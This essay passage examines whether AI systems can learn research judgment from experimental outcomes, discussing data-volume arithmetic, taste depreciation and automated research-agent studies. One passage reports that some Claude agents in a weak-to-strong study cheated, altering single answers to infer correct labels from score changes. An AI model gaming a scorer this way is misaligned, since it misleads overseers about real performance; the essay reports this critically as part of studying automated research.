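The value of b matters more than the size of the training set. Ten times the data halves the error at b = 0.3, but at b = 0.1 halving it takes about a thousand times the data. Even 700,000 pairs at full value would therefore reduce the error less at b = 0.1 than 6,000 would at b = 0.3.

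Some errors are also unavoidable, because a project's success depends partly on luck. Suppose a scientist picks the worse of two ideas 40 percent of the time. If all these errors came from inexperience, 150 times the data would reduce the error rate to 9 percent at b = 0.3. But if luck caused 30 of the 40 percentage points, only the other 10 could shrink, and the error rate would fall to about 32 percent. The AI system would then be better than the scientist, but not by enough to transform research.

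### Reading and doing

Learning from published pairs is more like reading than like doing a project, so comparing the training sets with what scientists read would be fairer. A scientist who reads 200 papers a year for thirty years reads 6,000, which eliminates the 150-fold advantage. The 700,000 pairs would still be more than 100 times that number, though a scientist presumably learns more from a whole paper than a model learns from two titles and abstracts.

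AI systems can read more than people, so the data-volume argument can still hold despite this objection. But it then depends on how much each reads, and the small number of outcomes a scientist sees first-hand in a career no longer supports it.

Developers can bring a model closer to the experience of running experiments by training it on records of them, including the ones that crashed. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that learned from such records and then predicted what new programs would do on the same machine learning tasks. Its predictions were better than those based on each task's usual results or on the record of a similar program. A similar program's record rarely gives the right cause of a failure, because changing a single line can produce a different error. The model was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, because that depends on the size of the model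 being trained, the amount of data and the length of training.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from many runs, but only about tactical choices on tasks it had already seen.

### Mentors and pretraining

Counting only a scientist's own outcomes leaves out what she learned from courses, papers and mentors. But models also start with a lot of knowledge, because developers train them on huge amounts of text (pretraining) before showing them any labeled outcomes. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two machine learning solutions without training on such comparisons. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 was right 58.8 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, and always choosing the more complex solution scored 50.8. So pretraining gave these models some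 judgment, but not much. Newer models may do better.

With the right prior knowledge, a learner may need very few examples. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns which research proposals a scientist prefers. It scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and initially weights them according to the field's general preferences. It then adjusts the weights to fit the scientist's choices, and adds a rule where the weights alone repeatedly fail to predict them. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, which was enough for the system to learn sharply different tastes, including cases where researchers disagreed about the same pair.

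The study measures which ideas scientists like, not which ones work. But a scientist might learn about outcomes in much the same way, by starting with her field's opinions and correcting them with the results of a few dozen projects. If so, 40 outcomes could be enough for her, and a model would need its thousands of examples mainly to learn the opinions she started with.

Fan and colleagues also found a way to get more out of each example. During training, a "teacher" model is given the outcome of a proposal, such as later papers and citations, while a "student" model is given only the proposal. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher uses the outcome to identify the cause and rewrite the student's scoring rules. For example, if the student overrated a proposal because it claimed to be novel, the teacher might add a rule requiring evidence for such claims. A plain label would show only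 that the student was wrong. This method raises w without adding any data.

### Judgment that wears out

Old outcomes lose value as a field moves on. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut includes this in a model of research taste. In his model, a researcher or a team accumulates taste by observing experiments, whether their own or other people's. Taste also depreciates, like a factory's machines, because people forget and because the open questions change. Sourbut describes this in words, but a simple way to write it is

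T(next year) = (1 − δ) × T(this year) + s × E

where T is the stock of taste, E is the number of experiments observed in a year, s is sample efficiency, and δ is the share of the stock that is lost each year.

Suppose a scientist sees one outcome a year and s is 1. If δ is 10 percent, her stock cannot exceed 1/0.1, or 10 outcomes' worth, and after thirty years it is about 9.6. In a faster field, with δ at 30 percent, it levels off at 3.3. A career total of 40 would therefore overstate what she can still use.

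A model's training data also loses value if nobody retrains the model. At a loss of 30 percent a year, its 6,000 pairs would be worth only about 170 new ones after ten years. In the long run, the number of new outcomes per year matters more than the total. That still favors AI, since scientists publish far more outcomes each year than any one of them could follow.

It is unclear how fast research judgment goes out of date. Tong and colleagues' best citation predictor stayed accurate on papers from 2025, the first year after its training data, but their largest Qwen2.5 model scored 81.5 percent on the main test and only 73.9 percent on the 2025 papers. That model had also done worse on the 2025 papers before this training, so outdated labels may not explain the drop. One year is a short test, because people use this judgment to choose what to work on for the next ten years.

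Sourbut also treats taste and computing power as multipliers. Doubling computing power allows twice as many experiments, and doubling taste makes useful experiments twice as frequent. He thinks AI could come to choose better experiments by observing many more of them, by learning more from each one, or by deliberating for much longer to make up for weak taste. He gives no measurements, but he expects steeply diminishing returns from deliberation.

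A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a system thinks of several experiments and runs the one it rates highest, and the experiments' true values follow a bell curve. If its ratings are perfect, the experiment it chooses from 10 will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the one it chooses from 1,000 about 3.2. A hundred times as much deliberation only about doubles the gain. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values, the gains are about 0.5 and 1.0. Raising the correlation to 0.6 would help about as much as the hundredfold increase in deliberation. A system that refines its earlier proposals, instead of starting from scratch each time, could do better.

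### Outcomes that AI agents produce

AI agents can now run experiments themselves, so they don't have to wait for scientists to publish. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes.

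The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent with correct labels, a PGR of 0.5 means the student reaches 70 percent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings in a forum, and they reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

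The agents had some advantages. Their 800 hours are about twenty working weeks for one person, and they could submit unlimited solutions for scoring, which in effect let them tune their methods on the test. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single answer and using the change in score to find out which answer was right.

Their ideas transferred only partly to new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. The team tried one of the top ideas on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's production systems, and the score improved by half a point, which could easily be noise. The team tried only that one idea in production and suspects that it set the test up badly, so the phrase "vanished in production" in the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* is a little strong.

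A rising score doesn't show that the agents learned to choose better methods, which is what matters for the data-volume argument. An agent that picked methods at random and learned nothing would still improve its best score over time, because it would keep the best result so far.

During development, the team saw some hints that the agents did learn. Agents that came up with ideas as they went did much better than agents that worked from a long list written in advance, partly because many ideas on the list sounded principled but failed. An agent can also read the log of a failed run, find a technical fault, fix it and try again, whereas a search program that receives only the score might drop the idea. The team hasn't tested these observations at full scale.

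When the agents chose their own directions, though, they soon converged on a few. When each agent started from a different direction, they progressed faster and reached a higher final score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore think it's debatable whether such research needs taste or just diversity. If agents can try nearly every idea, it hardly matters which they try first.

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found less benefit from assigned directions. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to stop ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving or flattering users. Starting from an experienced researcher's idea didn't help the agents, and neither did giving each agent on a team a different idea.

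They also tested how much the agents learned from each other. The agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score with the shared forum, and 17.1 percent without it. Skipping the initial literature review made a larger difference, lowering the figure from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, these agents gained at least as much from reading the literature as from each other's experiments.

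The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150, and they needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Comparing the researchers' ideas with the agents' first proposals would be a better test of judgment.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, came closer to the comparison needed here. They asked GPT-5 for ideas to improve the training of a small language model, and an automated system ran the experiments. In one version, GPT-5 saw the results of earlier ideas before proposing more. In the other, it proposed the same number of ideas, up to 240, without seeing any results. Its best idea was clearly better when it saw the results, so the outcomes improved its later choices.

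As outcomes accumulated over ten rounds of up to 80 ideas each, Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving, but GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon leveled off. The best method found cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human solution.

Si and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen3-30B, on the outcomes of its own ideas. It proposed 256 ideas for teaching mathematics to a small model in each of about 40 rounds. That is roughly 10,000 outcomes, or 250 times as many as an academic sees in a career. The average score of its ideas rose from 25 to 34 percent, counting failed runs as zero, but the score of the best idea in each round did not rise.

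On the language model problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last. The model had learned to make safe choices, like a student who only picks projects such as the resistance gene. The reward may be more responsible for this than the number of outcomes, since training for a high average does little to encourage risky ideas.

### From one problem to the next

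Each of these experiments stays within one problem, but a scientist's judgment is valuable because it carries over to her next project. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) points out that existing evaluations reset the agent before each new task, so they don't measure whether its experience carries over. It also cautions that keeping the experience doesn't necessarily help.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a way to test this. Partway through a task, the researchers erase an agent's notes and memory but leave its current solution in place, then compare its next step with that of an agent that kept everything. A second test checks whether experience from solved tasks improves an agent's work on a new one.

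Two papers show signs of transfer in narrower settings. The agent in *LegoSR* (2026) looks for equations that fit a set of data and keeps a library of lessons, such as which methods suit noisy measurements. Lessons from some families of equations helped it with others. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026), an agent looks up past results before it decides whether an idea deserves a full experiment, and runs a small pilot experiment if they don't settle the question. This improved its research and reduced its calls to the underlying model.

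Agents' logs also record the failures that scientists leave out of their papers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest training future agents on these logs, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the published record. But the logs would cover only the problems that agents work on, and so far most of those have solutions that can be scored quickly and automatically.

In the follow-up study, for example, training a model took about 30 minutes on one processor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, because hundreds of attempts would be impractical. They suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents run only the most promising ones. That model would need research judgment, most of all where outcomes are scarce. Agents working on the microbiology student's riskier question could plan experiments much faster than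 she can, but they would have to wait just as long for the bacteria to grow.
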